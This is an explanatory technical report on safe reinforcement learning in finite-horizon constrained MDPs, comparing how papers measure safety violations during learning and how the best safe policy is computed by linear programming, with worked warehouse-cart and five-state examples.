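# Learning a safe policy in a finite-horizon Markov decision process without violating safety along the way

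## What is the learner asked to do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It observes the result and reward of each action, and over many attempts it moves towards the behaviour that brings the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning also limits the harm the agent may cause. Often the limit applies only to the behaviour the agent has learned by the end of training. In a stricter version of the problem, the limit applies from the first attempt, when the agent still knows little about what its actions do.

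In the strict version, the agent acts in short rounds called episodes and has to learn how its environment responds. It must find the best behaviour that stays within the limit, and every behaviour it tries along the way must also stay within it.

### Why the practice itself has to be safe

An agent learning to control a real vehicle or power grid can cause harm through its mistakes, unlike one learning a board game. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that should reach its destination as fast as possible without crossing the middle of the road. It also lists power systems as a field where violations during learning may be unacceptable. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) starts with milder cases. A wireless system has to limit the average power it radiates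 to protect its users' health and its battery, and a self-driving car has to limit how often it brakes and accelerates to keep its passengers comfortable. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2026) adds clinical decisions, which can have adverse but reversible outcomes.

The underlying difficulty is that an agent learning online can in principle assess how safe a policy is only by following it, as the same three researchers observed two years earlier in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2024). Testing a policy therefore risks violating safety.

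The standard formalism limits an average over many runs, which suits some of these cases better than others. It suits radiated power well, because radiated power is already an average. But crossing the middle of the road is a single event that may kill someone, and a limit on the average number of crossings still allows a few.

### The environment and the policy

Researchers usually describe such an environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018) set out the episodic form that much of the later work builds on in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* A toy example shows all its parts. Suppose a cart carries parcels through a warehouse. On each trip it starts at a junction and takes either a short aisle with a slippery floor or a long aisle with a dry one. It ends up on clear floor or against a shelf, and from there it drives on to the loading bay.

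A state $s$ is everything about the present situation that bears on what happens next, such as "at the junction" or "against a shelf". An action $a$ is something that the agent can do there, such as "take the short aisle". The transition kernel $P$ is the table of probabilities that links them: $P_h(s'|s,a)$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. For the cart, let

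$$P_1(\text{shelf}\,|\,\text{junction},\text{short}) = 0.3, \qquad P_1(\text{shelf}\,|\,\text{junction},\text{long}) = 0.1.$$

"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the cart reached the junction.

Each step also brings a reward $r_h(s,a)$ between 0 and 1. The cart earns 1 for choosing the short aisle and 0.6 for the long one, because the parcel then arrives late. An episode is one run from the starting state $s_1$ to the end, and the horizon $H$ is the number of steps in it. For the cart, an episode is one trip, and $H = 2$. The learner plays $K$ episodes. Some problems have no fixed horizon. Mazumdar and colleagues, for example, let an episode end when the agent reaches a goal or a forbidden state, and assume only that this happens within some maximum number of steps, $T_{\max}$.

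A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting that gives the probability $\pi_h(a|s)$ of taking each action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. It can be random, such as "toss a coin at the junction", or deterministic, such as "always take the long aisle".

Two functions measure how good a policy is. The value function is the total reward to expect from step $h$ to the end of the episode, starting in state $s$ and following $\pi$:

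$$V_{r,h}^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=h}^{H} r_t(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_h=s\Big].$$

At the junction its value is 0.6 for "always long" and 0.8 for the coin toss. The Q-function is the same expectation with the next action fixed and the policy in charge only afterwards:

$$Q_{r,h}^{\pi}(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s'|s,a)\,V_{r,h+1}^{\pi}(s').$$

For the cart, taking the short aisle at the junction has a Q-value of 1 under every policy. $V_r^{\pi}$ written without a step or state means the value of the whole episode from its starting state.

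### The safety limit

A constrained MDP (CMDP) has a safety cost $c_h(s,a)$ as well as a reward. In the standard set-up, this cost also lies between 0 and 1. The cart incurs a cost of 1 when it is against a shelf and 0 otherwise. Expected costs add up as rewards do, so each policy has a cost value $V_c^{\pi}$ and a cost Q-function, with $c$ in place of $r$ in the formulas above. The cost Q-value of the short aisle is $0 + 0.3\times 1 + 0.7\times 0 = 0.3$ expected bumps.

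The problem statement then takes one line, with $b$ for the largest expected cost per episode that a policy may have:

$$\max_{\pi}\; V_r^{\pi} \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^{\pi}\le b.$$

A policy that meets the constraint is a safe policy. Papers differ in notation. Liu and colleagues write the limit as $\tau$, while Bura and colleagues write it as $\bar C$ and minimise an objective cost where others maximise a reward. Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, require the total of a "utility" $g$ to be at least $\rho$ instead of limiting a cost. The two forms are equivalent, since the total of $g$ is at least $\rho$ exactly when the total of $1-g$ is at most $H-\rho$.

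Suppose the cart's limit is 0.2 bumps per trip. Always taking the short aisle earns the most but breaks the limit. Always taking the long aisle is safe but uses only half the allowance. The best safe policy takes each aisle half the time, which uses the allowance exactly and earns 0.8. Bura and colleagues note that an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a CMDP may not. Given the kernel, a linear program finds the best mixture.

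### Learning under the limit

The learner does not know the transition kernel. At the start of episode $k$, it chooses a policy $\pi_k$ using only data from earlier episodes. It then follows $\pi_k$ until the episode ends and records the states, actions, rewards and costs. Liu and colleagues also assume that the rewards and costs are unknown and that the learner observes them with noise.

Safety is a demand on every one of these policies. Liu and colleagues require that

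$$\Pr\big(V_c^{\pi_k}\le b \ \text{ for all } k=1,\dots,K\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small failure probability that the user picks, say 0.01. The allowance for failure is there because the learner decides from random data, and an unlucky run of data can mislead it. The demand concerns a policy's expected cost, so a single trip that ends against a shelf breaks nothing; other measures of violation are looser or tighter.

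Bura and colleagues point out that this demand is awkward because the kernel determines which policies are safe. A learner that doesn't know the kernel must use only safe policies without knowing exactly which policies are safe. It starts with no information about the environment, so *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) and most work of this type assume that the learner is given one safe policy at the outset.

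The standard score for learning is regret, the reward lost over all episodes by comparison with the best safe policy $\pi^\star$:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_r^{\pi^\star}-V_r^{\pi_k}\big).$$

A learner that never improves has regret proportional to $K$. Theorists aim for regret that grows more slowly, typically in proportion to $\sqrt K$. At that rate, running a hundred times as many episodes cuts the average regret per episode to a tenth.

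For the cart, three simple policies give these figures:

| Policy at the junction | Expected reward | Expected bumps | Within the limit of 0.2? | Regret after 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the long aisle | 0.6 | 0.1 | Yes | 20 |
| Each aisle half of the time | 0.8 | 0.2 | Yes | 0 |
| Always the short aisle | 1.0 | 0.3 | No | −20 |

The last row shows that regret can be misleading on its own. A learner can outperform the best safe policy by being unsafe, which makes its regret negative. Bura and colleagues avoid this by defining regret only for learners whose every policy is safe.

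### Learning without a simulator

The difficulty of the task depends on where the data come from. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) distinguish three sources in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. A learner with a simulator, also called a generative model, can sample the outcome of any action in any state, any number of times. An online learner sees only the consequences of its own actions. An offline learner has only a fixed record of past behaviour.

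The safe-learning problem is online. The learner sees whole trajectories from the start of an episode and, as Jin and colleagues specify for the unconstrained case, it cannot query an arbitrary state and action or reset in the middle of an episode. The cart, for example, has to drive to the far end of the slippery aisle to find out what happens there. This condition is called "simulator-free".

A perfect simulator would remove most of the difficulty, because the cart could try the short aisle ten thousand times on a computer without damaging any shelves. Wei and colleagues mention the argument that a perfect simulator makes exploration unnecessary, but add that for complex environments one is often as hard to build as a model of the CMDP itself. Several well-known algorithms for constrained problems still assume a perfect simulator. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach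 to constrained Markov decision processes*, object that an agent learning in the real world may not have one.

### Two meanings of "model-free"

In this field, "the model" means the transition kernel, often together with the reward function. Authors use "model-free" in two ways.

Some use it for a situation, in which nobody supplies the kernel in advance. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) draws the line there: methods are model-based if they start from an accurate description of the rewards and transitions, and model-free if they have to rely on data from the agent's interactions. Mazumdar and colleagues follow this usage in their 2024 paper. They describe their setting as model-free and say that their algorithm needs no process model. Yet before each episode the algorithm computes an estimate of the kernel from its visit counts,

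$$\hat P_k(s'|s,a) = \frac{N_k(s,a,s')}{\max\{N_k(s,a),\,1\}},$$

where $N_k(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and $N_k(s,a,s')$ how often it then landed in $s'$. If the cart has tried the short aisle ten times and hit a shelf in four of them, the estimate is 0.4, against a true value of 0.3. The algorithm chooses its next policy with the help of this table.

Bura and colleagues estimate the kernel with the same ratio of counts, kept separately for each step of the episode, and call their method "model-based". The related-work section of *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows the clash by listing both algorithms under the model-based case.

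Other authors use "model-free" for algorithms that never estimate the kernel. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* makes the same distinction. It defines reinforcement learning by the absence of a model in advance, then separates methods that learn a model first from methods that learn a controller without one. Wei and colleagues use the second kind. Their learner keeps a table of Q-values for the reward, another for the constraint, and a single number that tracks how far it has fallen short of the constraint so far. Ni and Kamgarpour keep only the parameters of a policy and adjust them directly, though in an infinite-horizon setting with discounted rewards.

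Memory use is a sharper test of whether an algorithm is model-free. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, a full estimate of the transition kernel can take $S^2AH$ numbers, while a Q-table takes $SAH$. For 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, that is 2,000,000 entries against 20,000. *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021) counts an algorithm as model-free only if its memory grows more slowly than $S^2AH$, however much data it processes. The 2024 algorithm of Mazumdar and colleagues stores a count for every possible transition, so it is model-based by this test.

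Methods that save memory by not estimating the kernel can need more data. Chen and colleagues report that kernel-estimating methods reach the best possible sample efficiency in the simulator, online and offline settings, while many classical methods without a kernel, including standard Q-learning, fall short in some regimes. It is an open question whether any method can match that efficiency in every regime and keep its memory advantage. The gap can be small. Without a safety constraint, the Q-learning variant of Jin and colleagues comes within a factor of $\sqrt H$ of the lowest possible regret. But each extra sample on a real vehicle or patient is another trial, so the difference matters more here than in a video game.

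This report calls the two kinds of method "kernel-estimating" and "kernel-free", whatever their authors call them. Partial knowledge of the kernel does not change a method's label. For example, in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the learner knows which transitions are possible and must estimate only their probabilities, so their method is kernel-estimating.

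## What counts as a safety violation during learning?

Papers on safe learning count violations in several ways, so two guarantees of "zero violation" can allow very different amounts of harm. Some measures apply only to the final policy, some take a total over all $K$ episodes, and some apply to each episode separately. Measures also differ in what they limit within an episode, which may be the expected cost, the chance of a bad run or the cost of each step.

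The measures that limit the expected cost come first, from the loosest to the strictest. They are easier to compare with a symbol for how far the policy of episode $k$ lies above the limit:

$$e_k = V_c^{\pi_k} - b.$$

This excess is positive when the policy is unsafe and negative when it has room to spare.

### Safety at the end or on average

The loosest guarantees concern only what the learner has at the end. Either its last policy is safe, or its policies are safe on average, up to a small error $\varepsilon$:

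$$V_c^{\pi_K}\le b \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}V_c^{\pi_k}\le b+\varepsilon.$$

The average is the expected cost of a "mixture policy", which picks one of the $K$ learned policies at random before an episode and follows it to the end. A mixture policy can be safe even if many of the policies in it are unsafe.

Guarantees of this sort are common. Ni and Kamgarpour compare seven policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust a policy's parameters directly. Five bound only the average violation, one guarantees that the last policy is safe, and one keeps every policy safe. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) record whether each algorithm guarantees safety during training or only after convergence. Of the online algorithms they list for limits on expected total cost, only DOPE, by Bura and colleagues, guarantees safety during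 training.

### How violations cancel

Many theory papers report a running total over the episodes. The simplest is the signed sum:

$$\mathrm{Violation}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k .$$

Dividing the signed sum by $K$ gives the mixture policy's excess, so bounding the sum is equivalent to the average guarantee. If the sum grows in proportion to $\sqrt K$, the excess shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$.

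The weakness is that negative terms offset positive ones. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, called this "error cancellations". Suppose the limit is 1 and the learner alternates between a policy that costs 1.8 and one that costs 0.2. For an even number of episodes,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k = 0.8-0.8+0.8-0.8+\dots = 0,$$

while the overshoots alone add up to $0.8\times K/2 = 0.4K$. After 1,000 episodes, 500 have broken the limit, by 400 units of cost in total. A paper that uses the signed sum can report this as zero violation. The zero-violation guarantee of Triple-Q, the algorithm of Wei and colleagues, rests on a measure of this kind.

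Primal-dual and dual methods, a common family of algorithms, tend to produce this pattern. They look for the policy with the highest reward after subtracting the safety cost multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. They increase $\lambda$ after an unsafe episode and decrease it after an episode whose safety cost is below the limit.

With a penalty of $\lambda$ per bump, the short aisle is worth $1-0.3\lambda$ to the warehouse cart and the long one $0.6-0.1\lambda$, which are equal at $\lambda=2$. When $\lambda$ is just below 2, the cart takes the short aisle and exceeds its limit of 0.2 bumps by 0.1, which pushes $\lambda$ above 2. It then takes the long aisle and stays 0.1 under the limit, so $\lambda$ falls back. If $\lambda$ moves by equal steps, the cart alternates forever. The 0.1 over and the 0.1 under cancel, so the average violation is zero. The rewards of 1 and 0.6 average 0.8, as much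 as the best safe policy earns, so the regret is also zero. Both measures are zero even though the cart is unsafe on every second trip and never settles on the best safe policy.

In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) argue that the cancellations come from the algorithms, not from loose proofs. The standard primal-dual method circles around the best safe policy and converges only on average. They added damping terms to stop the circling. In experiments in simple environments, the damped version's total overshoot grew more slowly than the number of episodes, while that of the undamped versions did not.

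Some papers clip the total at zero after adding it up. With $[x]_+$ for the larger of $x$ and 0, their measure is

$$\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k\Big]_+ .$$

Clipping at this stage keeps the measured violation from going negative, but episodes can still cancel each other out. Liu and colleagues use this measure for the "bounded violation" half of their work, in which the total stays below a constant however long the learner runs. The alternating learner would pass that test, since its total only moves between 0.8 and 0. For the "zero violation" half, they use a much stricter measure that applies to every episode separately.

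The cancelling measure is still in use. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives one guarantee for "relaxed" feasibility, where the learner uses a slightly raised limit, and one for "strict" feasibility, where it uses a lowered limit. Both guarantees use the clipped total, so even the strict one does not make each episode safe. In its experiments, *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) subtracts the limit from the mean cost of 48 episodes at each iteration, adds up the results across iterations and clips only the final sum.

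In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, Zuo and He (2025) use the signed sum for a harder problem, in which the learner does not know the limit either. One of their examples is a self-driving car that enters a country with different traffic laws. Their algorithm, SPOT, observes noisy samples of the limit and averages the most recent ones, over a window that grows as learning goes on. It can shift this estimate by a margin of error, either towards caution or towards freer exploration. Zuo and He prove that SPOT's regret and violation both grow in proportion to $\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors, which matches what similar methods achieve with a known limit. But the total violation may keep growing, and safe episodes may offset unsafe ones in the sum.

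### Adding up only the overshoots

Clipping each episode before adding prevents the cancellation:

$$\mathrm{Violation}_{+}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}[e_k]_+ .$$

Authors call this the "hard", "strong" or "positive" violation. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) explains that its purpose is to stop a learner from making up for large early violations by playing very safe policies later. Any bound on this sum also bounds the signed sum, but as *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (2024) notes, the reverse is not true.

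Bounds on the overshoots are harder to prove. Efroni and colleagues proved a bound of order $\sqrt K$ for algorithms that solve a linear program before each episode. For their algorithms based on Lagrange multipliers, they could bound only the signed sum, and they left open whether a stronger bound was possible. Müller and colleagues gave the first efficient primal-dual algorithm whose overshoots grow more slowly than $K$, at a rate of about $K^{0.93}$. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) reduced the rate to $\sqrt K$. Ignoring constants, this lowers the bound over a million episodes from about 380,000 units of overshoot to 1,000.

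A bound of order $\sqrt K$ still permits many violations. Suppose the limit is 1 and the bound allows a total overshoot of 100 in 10,000 episodes. The learner could reach that total by exceeding the limit by 0.8 in 125 episodes, or by 0.01 in all 10,000, in which case no episode would be safe. The bound does prevent frequent large overshoots. At most 1,000 of the 10,000 episodes can exceed the limit by 0.1 or more, and this maximum share falls as $K$ grows.

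Bounds of order $\sqrt K$ on the overshoots also exist for adversarial CMDPs, in which the objective and the safety cost may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. Here the learner sees each episode's objective and cost only after the episode ends. Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, credit Roy and Das with such a bound for adversarial CMDPs that treat every state separately, and prove one for linear adversarial CMDPs. In the linear case, the objective, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in $d$ known features of the state and action, which lets the method handle very large state spaces.

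The first of the two algorithms bounds regret and the signed sum. The second bounds regret and the overshoots at the same rate. It increases the weight on safety only when it estimates an overshoot, so a low-cost episode no longer offsets an unsafe one.

Neither result means zero violation. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on the overshoots is

$$\sqrt{d^3H^4K}+\sqrt{dH^5K}+d^3H^4 .$$

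With 10 features, 10 steps, a million episodes and the hidden factors set to 1, the bound is about 14 million. Even the worst possible learner could overshoot by only 10 million in total, because a 10-step episode can overshoot by at most 10. At 100 million episodes the bound falls to about 0.5 per episode. It is therefore useful only over the very long run and puts almost no limit on violations in the early episodes, when the learner knows least.

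Zero violation is also a demanding requirement in this setting, because the learner cannot check a policy against a safety cost it has not yet seen, unless it is given a policy that is safe under all the safety costs.

### Safety in every episode

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* objects that an algorithm with a growing total of overshoots is still unsuitable where a single violation can cause serious problems. The remedy is to require that the total be exactly zero. No term in the sum of overshoots is negative, so the total is zero only if every term is:

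$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}[e_k]_+=0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad V_c^{\pi_k}\le b\ \text{ for every } k .$$

This is episode-wise safety, the demand that Liu and colleagues place on a learner with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Papers use the word "hard" to mean different things. Yu and colleagues use "hard constraint violation" for the sum of overshoots, which may grow. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) uses "hard constraints" for limits that every episode's policy meets with high probability. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses "hard constraints" for limits that hold with probability one on every run.

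Episode-wise safety leaves three gaps. The first is that the guarantee can fail, with probability up to $\delta$ over the whole run of $K$ episodes. If unrepresentative data cause it to fail, any number of those episodes may be unsafe. A company that trains 1,000 robots independently with $\delta=0.01$ should be prepared for about ten of them to break the limit.

In theory, reducing $\delta$ requires only a slightly larger margin for uncertainty. The margin Liu and colleagues add grows with the square root of a logarithm of $1/\delta$. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and 10,000 episodes, cutting $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 widens it by about 9%.

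A second gap opens when the policy itself includes a coin toss. Zuo and Stradi analyse an algorithm called S-OPS, which starts with a baseline policy known to be safe. It also has a promising new policy, whose cost it can only bound from above. Before each episode it picks the baseline with probability

$$\lambda=\frac{w-b}{w-b_0},$$

where $w>b$ is the upper bound on the new policy's cost and $b_0$ is the baseline's cost. It then follows the chosen policy to the end of the episode.

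With a limit of 1, a baseline with expected cost 0.2 and an upper bound of 1.8 on the new policy's expected cost, $\lambda$ is one half. The expected cost before the toss is at most $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times1.8=1$, so the episode counts as safe. If the new policy's expected cost is in fact 1.8, the learner runs the same two policies as in the cancellation example, about equally often. The total overshoot is $0.4K$ if it alternates between them on a fixed schedule, but zero if it chooses by coin toss. This phase may not last long, because the learner's bounds tighten as it gathers data, but about half of its episodes still follow a policy that would be unsafe on its own.

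The third gap is that outcomes within an episode are also random. Castellano and colleagues give an example with two actions. "Left" brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and "right" ends the episode. If the expected damage may not exceed 5, an optimal policy chooses left with probability 5/6 each time. The average damage is 5, but about a third of episodes exceed 5 and about one in six reaches 10 or more. A policy that chooses left exactly five times and then right has the same expected reward and never exceeds 5.

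### Limits on a single run

One way to control individual runs is to limit the probability of a bad one. Wachi and colleagues call this a joint chance constraint:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\big(s_h \text{ is unsafe at some step } h\big)\le p .$$

The chance constraint differs from a limit on expected cost, as *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but the two are related. The probability of at least one visit to an unsafe state is never larger than the expected number of visits, so a learner that keeps the expected number below $p$ also meets the chance constraint.

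Replacing a limit on the probability of entering an unsafe region with the same limit on the expected number of unsafe steps can be far too cautious. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of entering an unsafe region and, if it does, stays there for 50 steps. Its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, so a limit of 0.01 on that number would reject the policy, even though it meets a 1% limit on the probability.

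The two limits are the same if an episode can contain at most one unsafe event. The cart can hit a shelf only once per trip, so 0.2 expected bumps means a 20% chance of a bump. The same holds when entering a forbidden state ends the episode, as in the "p-safety" of Mazumdar and colleagues, which limits the probability of reaching such a state before the goal.

Unlike $\delta$, $p$ is the risk that remains in each episode even when the guarantee holds. With $p=0.01$, a learner that stays within the limit may still have about 100 bad episodes in 10,000.

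The strictest measures leave no such allowance. An almost-sure limit applies to the total cost of every run, and a step-wise limit applies to each action:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}c_h(s_h,a_h)\le b\Big)=1
\qquad\text{or}\qquad
\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\big(c_h(s_h,a_h)\le b_h\big)=1\ \text{ for every } h .$$

The limit $b_h$ can vary from step to step, as speed limits do along a road. Wachi and colleagues show that an almost-sure limit on the total cost is a special case of a step-wise limit, in which the cost at each step must not exceed what is left of the budget. If the budget is 5 and the agent has already used 3, the cost of the next step can be at most 2.

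A policy must keep track of how much of its safety budget it has used. In the example of Castellano and colleagues, the only policy that meets the limit using only the current state always goes right, and it earns the least reward. They therefore add the remaining budget to the state.

Stricter measures usually reduce reward, and sometimes no policy can meet them. For example, both of the cart's aisles carry some risk of a bump, so no policy can rule bumps out. A learner that has to estimate costs from noisy data can usually guarantee a step-wise limit only with probability $1-\delta$.

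The table below sets the measures side by side.

| Measure | What it forbids | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Safe last policy | An unsafe policy at the end of learning | Any violation before the end |
| Safe average policy | An unsafe mixture of the learned policies | Unsafe individual policies, including the last |
| Signed sum of order $\sqrt K$ | An average excess that stays above zero in the long run | Unsafe episodes offset by very safe ones, even half of all episodes |
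| Sum of overshoots of order $\sqrt K$ | Frequent large overshoots in the long run | Large overshoots early on, or a small one in every episode |
| Episode-wise safety | Any policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit | Single runs above the limit, and any violation at all with probability $\delta$ |
| Limit $p$ on the probability of a bad run | Policies that enter an unsafe state in more than a share $p$ of runs | A share $p$ of bad runs, however severe |
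| Almost-sure limit on the total | Any run whose total cost exceeds the limit | A large cost in a single step, if the budget covers it |
| Step-wise limit | Any step that exceeds its own limit | A high total made up of many permitted steps |

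## How is the best safe policy found when the transition probabilities are known?

A planner that has the transition kernel, the rewards, the safety costs and the safety limit can compute the best safe policy without running any episodes. Many safe-learning algorithms solve this kind of planning problem before every episode. The safety limit makes it harder than ordinary planning because backward induction, the usual method, no longer works, and the best policy may have to choose some actions at random.

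### Why backward induction fails

Without a safety limit, a planner starts at the last step of the episode and finds the best action in each state. It then moves back one step at a time, using the values it has just computed:

$$V^{\star}_h(s)=\max_a\Big[r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'|s,a)\,V^{\star}_{h+1}(s')\Big],\qquad V^{\star}_{H+1}(s)=0 .$$

Backward induction relies on Bellman's principle that the best way to continue from a state depends only on that state. The principle fails when total expected cost is limited. Expected cost is an average over every way the episode might unfold, so the cost a policy may incur in one state depends on the cost it incurs in others, including states the agent won't visit in this episode.

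*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses an example by Haviv. A process runs forever and may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. With probability one half, it enters a branch with no decisions, where it spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state $y$, where two actions are available. Action $a$ brings 10 dollars per step. Action $b$ brings 20 dollars per step, but the process then spends 10% of its time in bad states.

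A planner that starts at $y$ picks $b$, because 10% is within the limit. If it starts at the beginning instead, it has to pick $a$ at $y$, because $b$ would bring the average to $0.5\times20\%+0.5\times10\%=15\%$, which is over the limit. The other branch's 20% leaves only 5% for $y$.

Haviv considered this a fault in the constraint itself, because an agent at $y$ knows it has escaped the bad branch, yet that branch still restricts it. Chong and colleagues call the concern legitimate but show that a form of Bellman's principle still holds. The optimal policy remains optimal at $y$ if the limit there is the leftover 5%. Backward induction can't use this fact directly, because the leftover depends on what the policy does everywhere else, which the planner hasn't decided yet.

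### The linear program

The best safe policy may also need to be random. A finite problem has only finitely many deterministic policies, so the cost limit usually falls between the costs of two of them, as it does for the warehouse cart. A random policy can bring the expected cost up to the limit.

Searching over random policies directly is awkward. The probability of reaching a state late in the episode involves products of the policy's probabilities at all the earlier steps, so the expected reward is a complicated polynomial. The standard solution, which Efroni and colleagues credit to a 1999 book by Altman, is to search over occupancy measures instead. With a fixed horizon, the occupancy measure of a policy is the table

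$$q_h(s,a)=\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(s_h=s,\;a_h=a),$$

which gives the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$. The expected reward is the sum of $q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)$ over all steps, states and actions, and the expected cost is the same sum with $c$ in place of $r$. Both are linear in $q$, so the planner can solve a linear program:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{q\ge 0}\quad & \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)\\
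\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a q_1(s,a)=\mathbb 1\{s=s_1\} &&\text{for every } s,\\
& \sum_{a'} q_{h+1}(s',a')=\sum_{s,a} q_h(s,a)\,P_h(s'|s,a) &&\text{for every } s' \text{ and } h=1,\dots,H-1,\\
& \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a)\le b .
\end{aligned}
$$

The first constraint puts the agent in its starting state. The second, the flow constraint, makes the probability of being in a state equal to the probability of arriving there from the previous step. The last constraint is the safety limit.

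To recover the policy, the planner divides each entry by the total for its state and step:

$$\pi_h(a|s)=\frac{q_h(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}q_h(s,a')} .$$

If the total is zero, the policy never reaches that state at that step, so any action can be assigned there. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2020) explains that every table that satisfies the flow constraints comes from some policy, so the best table gives the best policy.

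For the cart, let $x$ be the probability of taking the short aisle. The flow constraint gives the probability of being against a shelf at step 2 as $0.3x+0.1(1-x)=0.1+0.2x$. This can be at most 0.2, so $x\le0.5$. The reward, $0.6+0.4x$, increases with $x$, so the best choice is again the even split, $x=0.5$.

A problem with 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps has 20,000 variables, 2,000 starting and flow equations and one safety constraint. Efroni and colleagues expect such programs to require too much computation to be practical when the state space is very large.

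With one safety limit, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state at one step, and only between two actions. This follows from the linear program, which always has an optimal solution at a corner of the feasible region, where the number of positive variables is at most the number of constraints that involve them. Each state that the policy reaches at a given step contributes one equation and needs at least one positive variable, for the action taken there. The safety limit adds one more constraint, so at most one state at one step can have a second positive variable. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) states the general finite-horizon result, in which the number of random choices is at most the number of constraints.

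### A five-state example

Mazumdar and colleagues test their 2026 algorithms on a problem small enough to solve by hand. The agent starts in state 1. State 4 is unsafe, state 5 is the goal, and reaching either ends the episode. The probability of reaching state 4 may be at most $p=0.5$.

| State | Action | To state 2 | To state 3 | To state 4 (unsafe) | To state 5 (goal) | Objective cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
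| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |

The agent minimises the objective cost. Since every cost is negative, this is the same as maximising a reward of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4. In states 2 and 3, action 1 brings more reward but carries an 80% risk of ending in the unsafe state.

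Episodes here have no fixed length, so the occupancy measure drops the step index: $q(s,a)$ is the expected number of times per episode that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The safety limit also changes form. Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2021), in *Safe Dynamic Programming*, write the probability of hitting an unsafe state before the goal as an expected sum of one-step risks,

$$\sum_{s,a}q(s,a)\,\kappa(s,a),\qquad \kappa(s,a)=\sum_{u\ \text{unsafe}}P(u|s,a),$$

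where the sum covers only the time before the agent first reaches either set. The one-step risk $\kappa$ thus plays the part of the safety cost. For the five states, the constraints are

$$
\begin{aligned}
q(1,1)+q(1,2)&=1,\\
q(2,1)+q(2,2)&=0.9\,q(1,1)+0.1\,q(1,2),\\
q(3,1)+q(3,2)&=0.1\,q(1,1)+0.9\,q(1,2)+0.2\,q(2,2),\\
0.8\,q(2,1)+0.8\,q(3,1)&\le 0.5 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line limits the agent to an average of $0.5/0.8=0.625$ risky actions per episode. The risky action earns 0.3 more than the safe one in state 3, but only 0.1 more in state 2, where it also gives up a 20% chance of moving on to state 3. The agent should therefore take the risky action only in state 3, as often as the limit allows, which gives $q(2,1)=0$ and $q(3,1)=0.625$.

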